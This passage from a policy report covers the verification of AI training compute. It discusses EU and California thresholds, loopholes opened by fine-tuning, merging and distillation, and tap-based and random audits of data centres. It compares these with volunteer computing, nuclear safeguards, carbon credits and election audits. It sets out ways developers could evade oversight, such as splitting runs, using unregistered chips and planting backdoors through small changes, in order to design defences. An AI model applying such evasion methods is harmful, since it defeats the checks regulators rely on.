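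The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers that cross the limit as exceptional. Typical fine-tunes use far too little compute to cross it. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one seventy-thousandth of the lower limit.

#### California's running total

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following in 2027, according to the National Law Review. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications.

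The following example shows how runs that are each below the threshold can add up to more than 10²⁶.

| Stage | Operations | Running total | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | |
| Reasoning | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
| Programming | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 14% |
| Medicine | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 10.1 × 10²⁵ | 13% |

If one developer does all this work, its model crosses the EU's threshold during the original training and California's higher threshold during the medical training.

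Suppose three unrelated companies carry out the later stages, one after another. Each uses less than a third of the original computation, so none becomes a provider under the EU test, even though together they use 44%. But if they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. All three exceed that, so all three become providers.

The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of California's counting rule doesn't make clear whether the company that adds the medical training must include the earlier total in its own count. If it must, it has produced a model covered by the law while doing only 9% of the computation. If each company counts only its own operations, no single company has exceeded 10²⁶, even though the finished model has.

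### What the counting rules leave unclear

#### Separate owners

The EU test compares a modification with the "original model", but this term is ambiguous when several companies modify a model in turn. If it means the first version, every company in the example has a limit of 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If it means the version each company received, the last company's limit rises to 3.1 × 10²⁵. A long chain of modifications could then change a model a great deal without any company crossing its limit.

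Both sets of rules cover some forms of divided ownership. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates when applying the $500 million annual threshold for a "large" developer. A company therefore can't avoid the category by spreading revenue among subsidiaries, but unrelated companies are still counted separately. In the EU, when several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the European Commission usually regards the consortium's coordinator as the provider, so someone would be responsible for the whole of a shared run like Covenant-72B. Responsibility is less clear when people build on each other's published models without coordinating.

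#### Merged models

Developers can combine several fine-tunes of one model by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and ten unrelated people each used 5 × 10²³ to fine-tune it. Someone then merges the ten results. There are at least three ways to count the computation behind the merged model:

- The merger's own work is close to zero.
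- The original training plus the ten fine-tunes comes to 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold.
- Adding up the totals of the ten fine-tuned models gives 6.5 × 10²⁵, but this counts the original training ten times.

The middle figure best reflects the work that went into the model. But even if a regulator adopts it, the one-third test doesn't identify a responsible party, because each fine-tune used only 8% of the original computation and the merger used almost none.

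#### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations might get much of its ability from a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The Commission names distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to decide what counts as a separate model. The Commission's broad definition suggests treating the student as further development of the teacher if the same company owns both.

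If the teacher and student have different owners, the student may not count as a modification of the teacher, because it can have entirely new parameters. SB 53 raises a similar question, since its compute total covers fine-tuning and modifications. A regulator would also need evidence of distillation. The student's owner may not keep records of where its training text came from, and the teacher's owner may not know that anyone used its outputs for training.

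Whatever the rule, the regulator needs accurate figures to apply it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU and US rules have relied on developers to report their own computation. It also finds that neither jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the figures or confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

### What a sample of public fine-tunes can show

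Some developers publish their fine-tunes on public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. The regulator already has a list of these fine-tunes to sample from.

Suppose a hub lists one million fine-tunes and the regulator inspects 300 at random. If all 300 pass, the 1% bound calculated earlier still allows nearly 10,000 bad models. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calculates that 10,000 checks with no failures would lower the bound to 0.03%, or 300 bad models in this example.

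A few hundred checks are enough to estimate how common something is. If 120 of the 300 developers name their training data, the regulator can estimate that the share for the whole hub is between about 34% and 46%. It could use such a sample to see whether a new documentation rule was working. But the sample has only a 0.03% chance of including any particular model, so it is almost useless for finding a single dangerous one.

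A random sample of 300 would also be a poor guide to how much computation the million fine-tunes used in total, because a few large ones may account for most of it. If 100 fine-tunes used half of all the computation, the sample would miss all 100 of them 97% of the time, and the regulator would then underestimate the total by about half. The regulator would do better to check all the largest fine-tunes and take a random sample of the rest.

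An inspector who has only the model files can test how the model behaves and compare its parameters with those of the declared starting model. But the files generally don't show how much computation the training took, and the developer may have described the data inaccurately. To check claims about computation and data, the regulator needs training records that it can replay.

The number of models on a hub also differs from the number of training runs. One run can produce several uploads, such as checkpoints or compressed copies, while many companies never publish their fine-tunes. A clean sample from the hub provides no evidence about those unpublished models.

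### Random audits at declared sites

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could restrain the development of advanced AI. The proposed system is designed for an agreement in which rival states declare their data centres and let each other audit them. Neither state has to trust the other's chips or reveal its own models and customer data.

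#### Committing to everything that passes through

A *network tap* is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. In Cankaya's design, taps sit on the links that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Each tap calculates fingerprints of the traffic and sends only those fingerprints to the verifier. The site's owner keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and a record of what the servers were doing at each moment.

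To check that the verifier's taps aren't leaking secrets, the owner receives a copy of everything they send and recalculates the fingerprints. The copy comes from a splitter, a simple glass component that divides the light in a fibre, and both sides can inspect the splitter for tampering. The owner's equipment also converts the signal to electricity and back to light before it leaves the site, so that the taps can't hide information in the timing or colour of the light.

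The tap has no programmable software and doesn't interpret the traffic. The verifier does all the complicated analysis later, on a small random sample, which keeps the device simple and hard to attack. Because the analysis happens later, the verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate future methods of analysis.

#### Opening a random sample

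The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data. These go to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre. At least three separate systems examine the data, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

Each system checks the data against the fingerprints, repeats the declared calculation and tests whether it was allowed, for example by checking that the servers ran only approved models. The systems then compare their conclusions, and nothing leaves the sealed area unless they agree. If the work was permitted, the verifier learns little more than that the sample passed.

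If the data are missing or don't match the fingerprint, the owner fails the audit. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the three systems disagree. A dishonest system could disagree on purpose to leak one bit of secret information, so Cankaya proposes limiting how many such faults the two sides tolerate.

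#### Looking for hidden work

Fingerprints of the network traffic won't reveal work whose inputs and outputs bypass the taps. The design therefore adds guards, cameras, equipment inspections, and sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals. Cankaya doesn't expect to block every hidden channel, but thinks limiting them to less than a few thousand bits per second is much more achievable.

*Resource accounting* compares the work the servers could have done with the work their owner declared. If a group of servers can do 1,000 units of work a day and the owner can account for only 700, the verifier has to find out whether the remaining capacity was idle or went to a hidden run. Replays help because they show how heavily each declared job used the hardware.

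An optional test checks for data hidden in memory. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen parts of it, which the owner must return within a short time limit. If the owner had kept a secret model in that memory, some of the random data would have to be stored elsewhere and would take longer to retrieve. Testing the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and testing their disks would take hours.

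#### How close the system is to use

Cankaya calls the proposal a working draft and asks experts to point out its mistakes. Some parts already exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, for instance, and researchers have built a programmable switch that removes hidden signals from network traffic. But nobody has yet built the version the design requires, with its functions fixed in hardware. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a memory test can show whether data is in one server or the one next to it. The resource accounting still depends on unpublished work.

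The design also works better for answering users' questions than for training models. A group of a few hundred processors can answer questions without much outside communication, so taps around the group can capture the relevant traffic. For a large training run, the taps might have to surround the entire cluster or monitor the very fast connections inside it.

The cost is also uncertain. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the complete system to test whether it can meet these targets.

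Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single processor took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 300 random checks would take about 67 hours. That might be acceptable for a monthly audit, but these proofs don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI processors.

### Finding the sites that nobody declares

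Random audits of declared sites do not cover undeclared ones. Some proposals would require owners to register any cluster above a certain computing power. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study published in May, Rahman (2026) finds that developers could get around such thresholds, though doing so would have drawbacks.

The estimate comes from a simulator based on experiments with much smaller models. Rahman thinks the general finding is robust but the exact figures are uncertain for the largest runs. Epoch AI's doubts about whether internet-wide networks can find enough machines also apply here, although a wealthy developer could buy its own machines.

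Rahman also assesses possible remedies. The following ratings are judgements about how well each would work, and nobody has tested them in practice.

| Remedy | Effect on companies and other private groups | Effect on states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low |
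| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

#### Chip registries

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, and owners would have to report when a chip changes hands or goes out of use. A chip's replies to messages from servers at known locations could also prove roughly where it is. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server, because no signal travels faster than light.

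A registry would also help the regulator find gaps in its list of clusters. Suppose it picks 200 clusters at random from the chip records and finds only 160 of them on the list. It can then estimate that about 20% of the clusters in the chip records are undeclared, and start by investigating the 40 it found. This check would not reveal chips that are missing from both the records and the list.

Rahman points out that current chips don't support these location checks and that many can't be upgraded. The gap would last until the chips already in use became obsolete. Developers could also supplement registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

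#### Memory thresholds

A cluster's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, but the proposed thresholds are based only on computing power. Rahman recommends requiring registration for any cluster that exceeds either a computing limit or a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. A standard high-end AI server has half that much memory, so most small research groups wouldn't have to register.

Rahman estimates that the memory limit raises the cost of an illegal model at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by about 50%, which wouldn't stop a determined developer with enough money. But the developer would also need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality, and each extra purchase or hire could expose the operation.

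#### Whistleblower rewards

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. Rahman proposes a similar scheme for illegal training runs. It would work with existing hardware and become more effective as an operation grows. If each person involved has an independent 1% chance of reporting the run, the regulator has a 10% chance of hearing about it when ten people are involved and a 63% chance when 100 are.

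Such rewards would be less effective against another state's secret programme, whose employees may be hard to reach and have much more to fear. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports, but it doesn't cover illegal training.

#### Challenge inspections

In a *challenge inspection*, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, as they do under some arms control treaties. Equipment and records at one site can lead them to the others. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because a training run can continue after losing a few machines.

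Unlike a random audit, such an inspection needs a reason to suspect a particular place. Chip records, financial investigations and whistleblowers can provide one. The remedies therefore depend on each other, and Rahman doesn't expect any one of them to stop a determined state.

### Doubts about feasibility and intrusion

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware-based ways to monitor or control AI computation, from ready for use to speculative. Those an international treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, Ansari cites an estimate that chips with reliable built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even on the faster schedule, it would be more than five years before a treaty could rely on them.

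Simpler methods work best when nobody is trying to evade them. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many processors a customer used and for how long. But each company sees only its own customers' records, so someone could hide a run by splitting it among several providers. In tests where nobody disguised the work, programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested these programs on training jobs designed to look like other work.

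Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar conclusion about timing, since most of the methods they review need years of research. They are more optimistic about verification overall because physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras at known data centres. They also note that replaying another country's work would require a data centre that both sides trust, which is hard to achieve. Cankaya's sealed computers are meant to remove that requirement.

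Relying on access instead of technology makes verification more intrusive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that governments may refuse to open military data centres. Even an honest government would face this problem, because its rivals would want proof that these sites contain no undeclared AI chips. If states don't trust the monitoring equipment, they may demand full access to each other's work, which exposes secrets, or insist that the chips be switched off, which gives up the economic benefits of using existing models.

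False alarms could also damage an agreement. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of jobs a day, even though these are only a sample. If it checked two million and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise 20 false alarms a day. The two sides would need an agreed way to tell faults from cheating, because treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, while dismissing every alarm as a fault would give cheats an excuse. Cankaya leaves the details open.

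Barnett worries that a small share of untracked hardware can still be a large amount. If there were ten million AI chips in the world and governments tracked 99% of them, 100,000 would remain untracked. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they may leave no sales or ownership records.

Better training methods add to the difficulty. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. To keep covering such models, regulators would have to lower their thresholds and monitor ever smaller clusters, including many that belong to universities and ordinary businesses. Barnett therefore argues that an agreement meant to last would also have to restrict some AI research, which is harder to verify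 than the location of chips and would intrude on individual researchers' work.

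## Verification in volunteer computing, nuclear safeguards, carbon projects and elections

Volunteer computing projects, nuclear inspectors, carbon schemes and election officials all have to vouch for many more items than they can examine closely. After years of doing this, they know a good deal about which checks work and how people evade them. Useful comparisons cover which items are listed for sampling, who draws the sample, what the checker treats as the true answer, how much error the checker accepts and how people can cheat.

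### Volunteer computing

In volunteer computing, people let scientists run calculations on their home computers. Most projects use BOINC, which a team at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2002. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counts about 700,000 active devices, all anonymous and untrusted. Anyone can take part, as in an open training run, but the jobs are separate, so a wrong result in one doesn't affect the others. The project's server creates every job, so it has a complete list of them, and it decides which ones to check.

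#### Duplicate jobs

Nobody knows the right answer to a job in advance, so BOINC compares answers from different computers. The server sends each job to two computers and accepts the result if their answers match. If they don't, it sends the job to a third computer, and continues until enough answers match or it reaches a limit. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), about an astronomy project that uses BOINC, explains that the system treats only the project's own servers as trustworthy. The copies of a job go to different volunteers, which stops one person from confirming their own false result.

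Computers that run a task correctly can still return different results because of rounding, as they do in training. BOINC lets each project set a tolerance for these differences, but a tolerance doesn't work for many physical simulations, in which tiny differences grow until the final results look nothing alike. For these simulations, the server sends the second copy of a task only to a computer of the same class, such as one with the same operating system and processor model, so that two correct runs should give identical results. It can also require both computers to run the same version of the project's program.

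Checking every job this way at least halves the project's computing power. To avoid most of this loss, BOINC counts each computer's consecutive confirmed results. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and the share it duplicates falls towards zero as the count rises. Anderson reports that this brings the average close to one calculation per job. BOINC keeps a separate count for each program version, because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but unreliable on its graphics card.

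*SETI@home* (2025), an account of the project that searches radio signals for signs of alien civilisations, describes a similar system. It still occasionally duplicated jobs given to trusted computers, and a single mismatch made a computer untrusted until it had returned several more valid results. Staff at MilkyWay@home, another astronomy project, planned to check a share of each computer's jobs equal to its recent error rate, with a minimum of 10%. For a computer with a perfect record, the project would then need about 1.1 calculations per job.

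Volunteers earn credits for their work, and some have tried to earn them without doing the work. Comparing two computers' answers doesn't reliably catch this when one answer is much more common than the others. If a project tests whether large numbers are prime, for example, a cheat can always answer "no" and will usually match the other computer. Anderson's remedy is to have the program also return numbers from the middle of the calculation, which a cheat can't guess.

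#### Spot checks and credibility

Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* examines an alternative that requires less computation. The server rechecks a random share $q$ of each computer's results. If a result is wrong, the server bans the computer and redoes all the jobs that computer has submitted. With these checks, the whole computation takes $1/(1-q)$ times as long, or 1.11 times as long when 10% of results are checked.

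A saboteur that falsifies everything is soon caught, so it does more damage by cheating rarely. If a share $f$ of the computers are saboteurs and each computer does $n$ jobs in a batch, Sarmenta finds that even the most damaging rate of cheating leaves an average error rate of at most about

$$\frac{1}{q\,n\,e}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}$$

where $e$ is 2.718. With 10% checks, 20% saboteurs and 500 jobs per computer, the bound is 0.18%. But this assumes that a ban is permanent. If saboteurs can leave after $l$ jobs and return under new names, the bound becomes $f/(ql)$. For ten jobs per name, that is 20%, which is no better than having no checks.

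Sarmenta therefore combined spot checks with duplication by calculating the *credibility* of each result, meaning the probability that it is correct given what the server knows. Suppose each of three computers has a record that makes its results 95% credible, and wrong answers always match. Two matching results are then 99.7% credible, and three are 99.99% credible. The server keeps sending out copies of a job until the result's credibility passes a chosen threshold, so jobs done by computers with good records need fewer copies.

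In a simulation with 200 computers, 20% of them saboteurs, this took about three times as much computation as having no checks and let through one wrong result in a million. Sarmenta calculates that duplication alone would have taken more than 32 times as much as having no checks. A version that used the duplicates as spot checks took just over 2.5 times as much, even without permanent bans.

#### How real computers fail

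The simulated saboteurs cheated at a constant rate, but real computers are less regular. *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids* (Kondo, Araujo and colleagues, 2006) examined the results of about 600 volunteers' computers over three months. Only 0.2% of results were wrong, but 35% of the computers returned at least one wrong result. The worst tenth of those computers returned 70% of the wrong results.

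Banning that worst tenth would have removed most errors and lost the project less than 5% of its useful work, while banning every computer that ever made a mistake would have lost it about 40%. A good record also predicted future reliability poorly, because about half the computers that made errors in one period had made none in the period before.

Spot checks are good at catching computers that often return wrong results, but they tend to miss those that do so only occasionally. Kondo and colleagues estimated that each computer would have to complete more than 5,300 jobs before 10% spot checks reduced the error rate to one in 100,000. Their formula actually gives about 17,000 jobs, which would take 46 years at one day per job. Duplicating every job immediately reduces the rate to about one in 80,000, but doubles the computing required.

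These results come from one program, and the check caught only badly formatted or impossible values, so it would have counted a plausible false answer as correct. The errors also seemed independent, which is why agreement between two computers was such good evidence. Agreement would be much weaker evidence if the computers belonged to people working together.

Kondo and colleagues also tested a way to make duplication less wasteful for long jobs. Both computers send fingerprints of their intermediate checkpoints, as trainers do in Verde, so the server can stop a job as soon as the fingerprints differ. In simulations with up to about 1,000 checkpoints per job, this saved 20 to 45% of the time.

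### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In 2024, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. States declare what they hold, and inspectors measure a random sample of the declared items. They can check a declaration against a physical fact, such as the amount of plutonium in a container.

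#### Matching the instrument to the theft

Inspectors start from the amount of material $M$ that they want to be able to detect if it goes missing. If each item holds an amount $x$, a state must empty at least $D = M/x$ items to obtain it, rounded up. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the sample size for $N$ items and a probability $\beta$ of missing the theft:

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

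This is the rule for short lists given earlier, without its small correction for the number of bad items.

Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms. A state could empty four containers or take a little from many. The table shows the formula's results for both strategies and one in between.

| Taken from each container | Containers affected | Containers to measure |
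|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 | 88 |
| Half | 8 | 51 |
| A tenth | 40 | 12 |

A state that empties whole containers needs to tamper with only a few, so inspectors have to check many, but a quick and crude instrument is enough. Detecting a 10% shortage takes a slow, precise measurement, but the state has to tamper with 40 containers, so 12 such measurements are enough. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among two or three instruments and uses the most precise one as little as possible. It calls the three kinds of theft *gross*, *partial* and *bias* defects.

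Inspectors can use a simple, crude test to check ponds of used reactor fuel. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) describes viewing devices that inspectors point at the water from above. Used fuel gives off a faint ultraviolet glow, so an inspector can distinguish it from a dummy.

The IAEA usually aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, depending on the material and the situation. In the example, the sample of 88 containers would fall to 11 at the 20% target and 32 at the 50% target. The actual chance of detection may be lower than the target if the instrument can miss a defect. The IAEA generally limits the chance of a false alarm to a small value such as 1%, because inspectors have to investigate each one.

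#### Seals

Nuclear inspectors can't measure everything again on every visit, so they put seals on containers they have already checked. On the next visit, they only need to check the seals for signs of tampering. A seal that connects a fuel container to something immovable can also spare them from lifting the container to inspect its underside. Similarly, a commitment to training records lets a verifier check whether the records have been changed since it was made.

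#### Hiding a theft in measurement error

A plant that processes nuclear material in bulk can never account for every gram. If it handles 10,000 kilograms a year and its books are uncertain by 0.1%, the uncertainty is 10 kilograms. A thief who takes 8 kilograms can enter the loss as "material unaccounted for", and it will look like ordinary measurement error. The thief can also record false losses to waste to make the books balance. The IAEA can limit this only by insisting on more accurate measurements and watching for losses that build up over time.

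Alternatively, a state can remove material and leave its records unchanged. Inspectors will then notice only if they measure an affected container. If each container is only slightly short, every measurement may still fall within the permitted error.

*The effectiveness of sampling plans* finds that adding up the differences across a group of containers detects such small shortages better. Suppose 25 containers are each short by one standard deviation of the measurement error, and inspectors investigate any difference of more than three standard deviations. Testing the containers one at a time has a 44% chance of raising an alarm. But the total shortage is five times the standard deviation of the total's measurement error, so applying the same rule to the total has a 98% chance. This works only if the errors are random, because more measurements don't help if the instrument always reads slightly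 high or low.

#### Material that nobody declared

Sampling declared containers cannot reveal an undeclared factory, so inspectors also look for physical traces. They wipe surfaces with very clean cloths, and a laboratory examines particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The composition of one particle can show what kind of material was there, sometimes long after the work ended. Inspectors can also sample air, water or soil over a wide area once the IAEA's board has approved the procedure.

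Finding traces of nuclear material doesn't always reveal what happened to it. In 2025, the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, but it couldn't determine whether the material involved was still outside its control.

The system also depends on inspectors' access to sites. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a *significant quantity* of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, within one month. After the military attacks on Iranian facilities in June 2025, its inspectors could not keep to that schedule. In November 2025, the IAEA's director general told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites but had not resumed full inspections.

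Even in peacetime, the IAEA is slow to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to an EU statement to the IAEA's board, the agency has reached this *broader conclusion* for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have signed the necessary agreements.

### Carbon projects

Carbon projects earn credits for preventing emissions, and buyers use the credits to offset their own emissions. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), many projects consist of thousands of small items, such as cooking stoves or tanks that turn manure into gas. The developer keeps the list of households, submits a sampling plan with the project's design documents, and surveys the sample.

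#### Confidence and precision

The purpose of the survey is to estimate a quantity, such as the share of stoves still in use. UNFCCC's *Sampling and surveys for CDM project activities and programmes of activities*, a standard from the UN's climate body, notes that projects commonly use 90% or 95% confidence and a precision of 10%. If the 10% is relative to the estimate and $p$ is the true share, the sample size for a large project is about

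$$n = \frac{z^2\,(1-p)}{0.1^2\,p}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. If 80% of the stoves are in use, the developer needs to visit 68 households for 90% confidence and 97 for 95%. If only half are in use, the numbers rise to 271 and 385.

A *programme of activities* lets an organiser register many small projects under one set of rules. Suppose a programme covers 50 villages of similar size. Sampling each village separately at 90% confidence would take 3,400 visits in total, while one sample for the whole programme at 95% confidence would take 97. The single sample would need more visits if use varied between villages and the surveyors visited only some of them, because of the design effect described earlier.

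The pooled sample gives a good estimate of the total but hardly any information about any single village. If one organiser had invented all the stoves in a village, the sample would include about two of them on average, and would miss them all 14% of the time. Two missing stoves would lower the estimate by only about two percentage points, well within the permitted error, so the fraud would be discovered only if somebody investigated the missing stoves instead of just counting them.

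A draft of UNFCCC's *Sampling and surveys* for the new carbon market under the Paris Agreement would tighten the rules by requiring 95% confidence and 10% precision for every sampled quantity, whatever the project's size. The draft contrasts this with the CDM's requirement of 90% confidence.

#### When the sample is precise and the answer is wrong

A precise survey doesn't make the number of credits precise. UNFCCC guidance gives the example of household gas tanks: knowing how many are working to within 10% doesn't mean that the calculated fall in emissions is equally accurate. The calculation also depends on other quantities. For stoves, it looks roughly like this:

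$$\text{credits} = \text{stoves} \times \text{share in use} \times \text{wood saved per stove} \times \text{non-renewable share} \times \text{emissions per tonne}$$

The *non-renewable share* is the part of the wood that doesn't grow back. Burning wood that grows back adds much less carbon dioxide to the air in the long run, so saving it earns no credit. If three of these quantities each had an independent random error of 10%, the result would have an error of about 17%. A bias is worse, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

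Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, compared five methods that stove projects use to calculate credits with published research and their own analysis. The most important problem was that projects set the non-renewable share too high. Projects also overestimated how many households adopted and used the new stoves, and underestimated how much people kept cooking with the old ones. Even the most accurate method, which meters fuel use directly, gave 1.5 times as many credits as the researchers' estimate.

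Suppose a project assumes that each stove saves 2 tonnes of wood a year and that 90% of it is non-renewable, when the true figures are 1.5 tonnes and 30%. The project will receive four times as many credits as it should. Visiting all 10,000 households instead of 97 would remove the sampling error in the share of stoves in use, but it would not correct this fourfold error. Household visits can't measure how fast the forest grows, which affects how much of the wood is non-renewable.

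Developers can gain from this without falsifying a survey, because each favourable assumption earns them more credits and an auditor who checks only that they followed the method will approve the result. *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, by Roth, Masera and colleagues, is a reply on behalf of people who work on clean cooking. It objects to remedies that would leave out the poorest households, but agrees that the methods urgently need improvement.

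### Elections

Voting machines count most ballots, but faults or hacked software can make the count wrong. A *risk-limiting audit* tests the result by having people read a random sample of the paper ballots. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes it as a recount that stops early once there is strong enough evidence that the reported result is correct. Otherwise, officials count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the election.

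The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. As *Auditing Elections* explains, a limit of 5% means that if the reported winner really lost, there is at least a 95% chance of a full hand count. A small counting error doesn't matter if the right person won, so the audit doesn't try to establish the exact number of votes.

#### How many ballots to read

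Suppose the machines report that Ana beat Ben by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. Officials can use a test that keeps a running score:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. Officials draw a ballot at random. They multiply the score by 1.1 if it is for Ana and by 0.9 if it is for Ben.
3. They stop and confirm the result if the score reaches 20. Otherwise they draw another ballot, and they can switch to a full count at any time.

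If the election were a tie, half the draws would multiply the score by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so on average it would stay the same. A score that starts at 1, can't fall below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, which is where the 5% limit comes from. If Ben really won, the chance is lower still.

If the reported result is right and the lead is 10 percentage points, officials have to read about 600 ballots on average to confirm it, almost regardless of how many people voted. With a lead of 2 points, they would have to read about 15,000. The sample grows with the inverse square of the lead, which is why Verified Voting (2020), an American group that campaigns for secure elections, stresses that close contests need more ballots.

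Officials can read far fewer ballots if the machines keep a record of each one that officials can match with the paper. One misread ballot changes the lead by at most two votes, so if Ana's 10-point lead is false, at least 5% of the records must be wrong. Checking about 60 ballots is then enough for a 5% risk limit, provided they all match their records. A 2-point lead requires about 300. If some ballots don't match, officials have to draw more.

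#### Trustworthy paper

The audit can only establish what the paper ballots show. IFES (2021), an organisation that supports elections around the world, lists paper records that voters can verify among the prerequisites for an audit. If voters don't check what the machine printed, or if someone swaps ballots in storage, the audit will confirm a false result. It could also overturn a correct result, because a full hand count replaces the machines' count.

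Officials also need a complete list of where the ballots are, called a *ballot manifest*. A guide by the Carter Center, which observes elections, covers both the manifest and the *chain of custody*, the record of who has held the ballots and when. Officials can't sample a box that is missing from the manifest, but they can compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted. Observers from rival parties can also watch officials draw and read the sample.

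### What carries over to AI training

The table sets the four schemes beside audits that replay training intervals.

| Scheme | What is listed | Who draws the sample | True answer | Accepted error | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer computing | Every job the project created | The project's server | Agreement between computers | Set by each project | Give the likeliest answer without calculating it |
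| Nuclear safeguards | Declared material | IAEA inspectors | A physical measurement | 10 to 80% chance of missing a theft | Hide losses in measurement error, or don't declare the site |
| Carbon projects | Registered households | The developer | A survey combined with assumptions | 10% either way, at 90 or 95% confidence | Choose favourable assumptions |
| Elections | All paper ballots | Officials, watched by observers | What people read on the paper | A risk limit such as 5% | Alter the paper before the audit |
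| Replay of AI training | Declared runs and their intervals | The verifier, using public randomness | A recalculation, within a tolerance | Depends on the audit fraction | Tamper with very few intervals, or don't declare the run |

Volunteer computing is the closest of these fields to distributed training, and some of its methods transfer directly. A coordinator could send each replay to a machine of the same type as the contributor's, as BOINC does for unstable simulations, and then check that the fingerprints match exactly. Many of the computers that Kondo and colleagues studied produced errors after an error-free period, which is another reason to keep auditing trusted contributors at a minimum rate.

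Bad results are harder to correct in training than in volunteer computing. When a BOINC project finds a bad computer, it can throw out that computer's results and redo those jobs. In a shared training run, every later update starts from a model that includes the bad updates. To remove them properly, the coordinator would have to return to a checkpoint from before the first bad update and repeat everything since. Duplicating all the work would prevent this but double the computation.

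The IAEA's use of different instruments also makes sense for training. A verifier can run checks that take little compute, like Gauntlet's, on every update and replay only a small sample. But the IAEA can rely on a few precise measurements only because a bomb takes a minimum amount of material, so a state that takes less from each container has to tamper with more of them. Training has a similar minimum when someone cheats to save money or hide a large run, since both involve a lot of computation. A backdoor has no such minimum, so an attacker can make each change small without having to make many more of them.

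Election audits are a good guide to when a client should stop checking. A client could replay five intervals and stop if they all matched closely, but continue if one came near the limit. To control the error rate, it would have to fix the stopping rule in advance, as election officials do. The comparison is weaker at the last step, a full check. Officials can count every ballot by hand, which is expensive but gives a definite answer. A client might replay all of a small fine-tune, but could hardly replay a run like Covenant-72B.

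Election officials also know how many wrong ballots it would take to change the winner, so they know how much error an audit must rule out. A verifier of training has no comparable basis for deciding how much cheating its sample must rule out, because nobody can say how many bad intervals a training run can contain and still produce a safe model.

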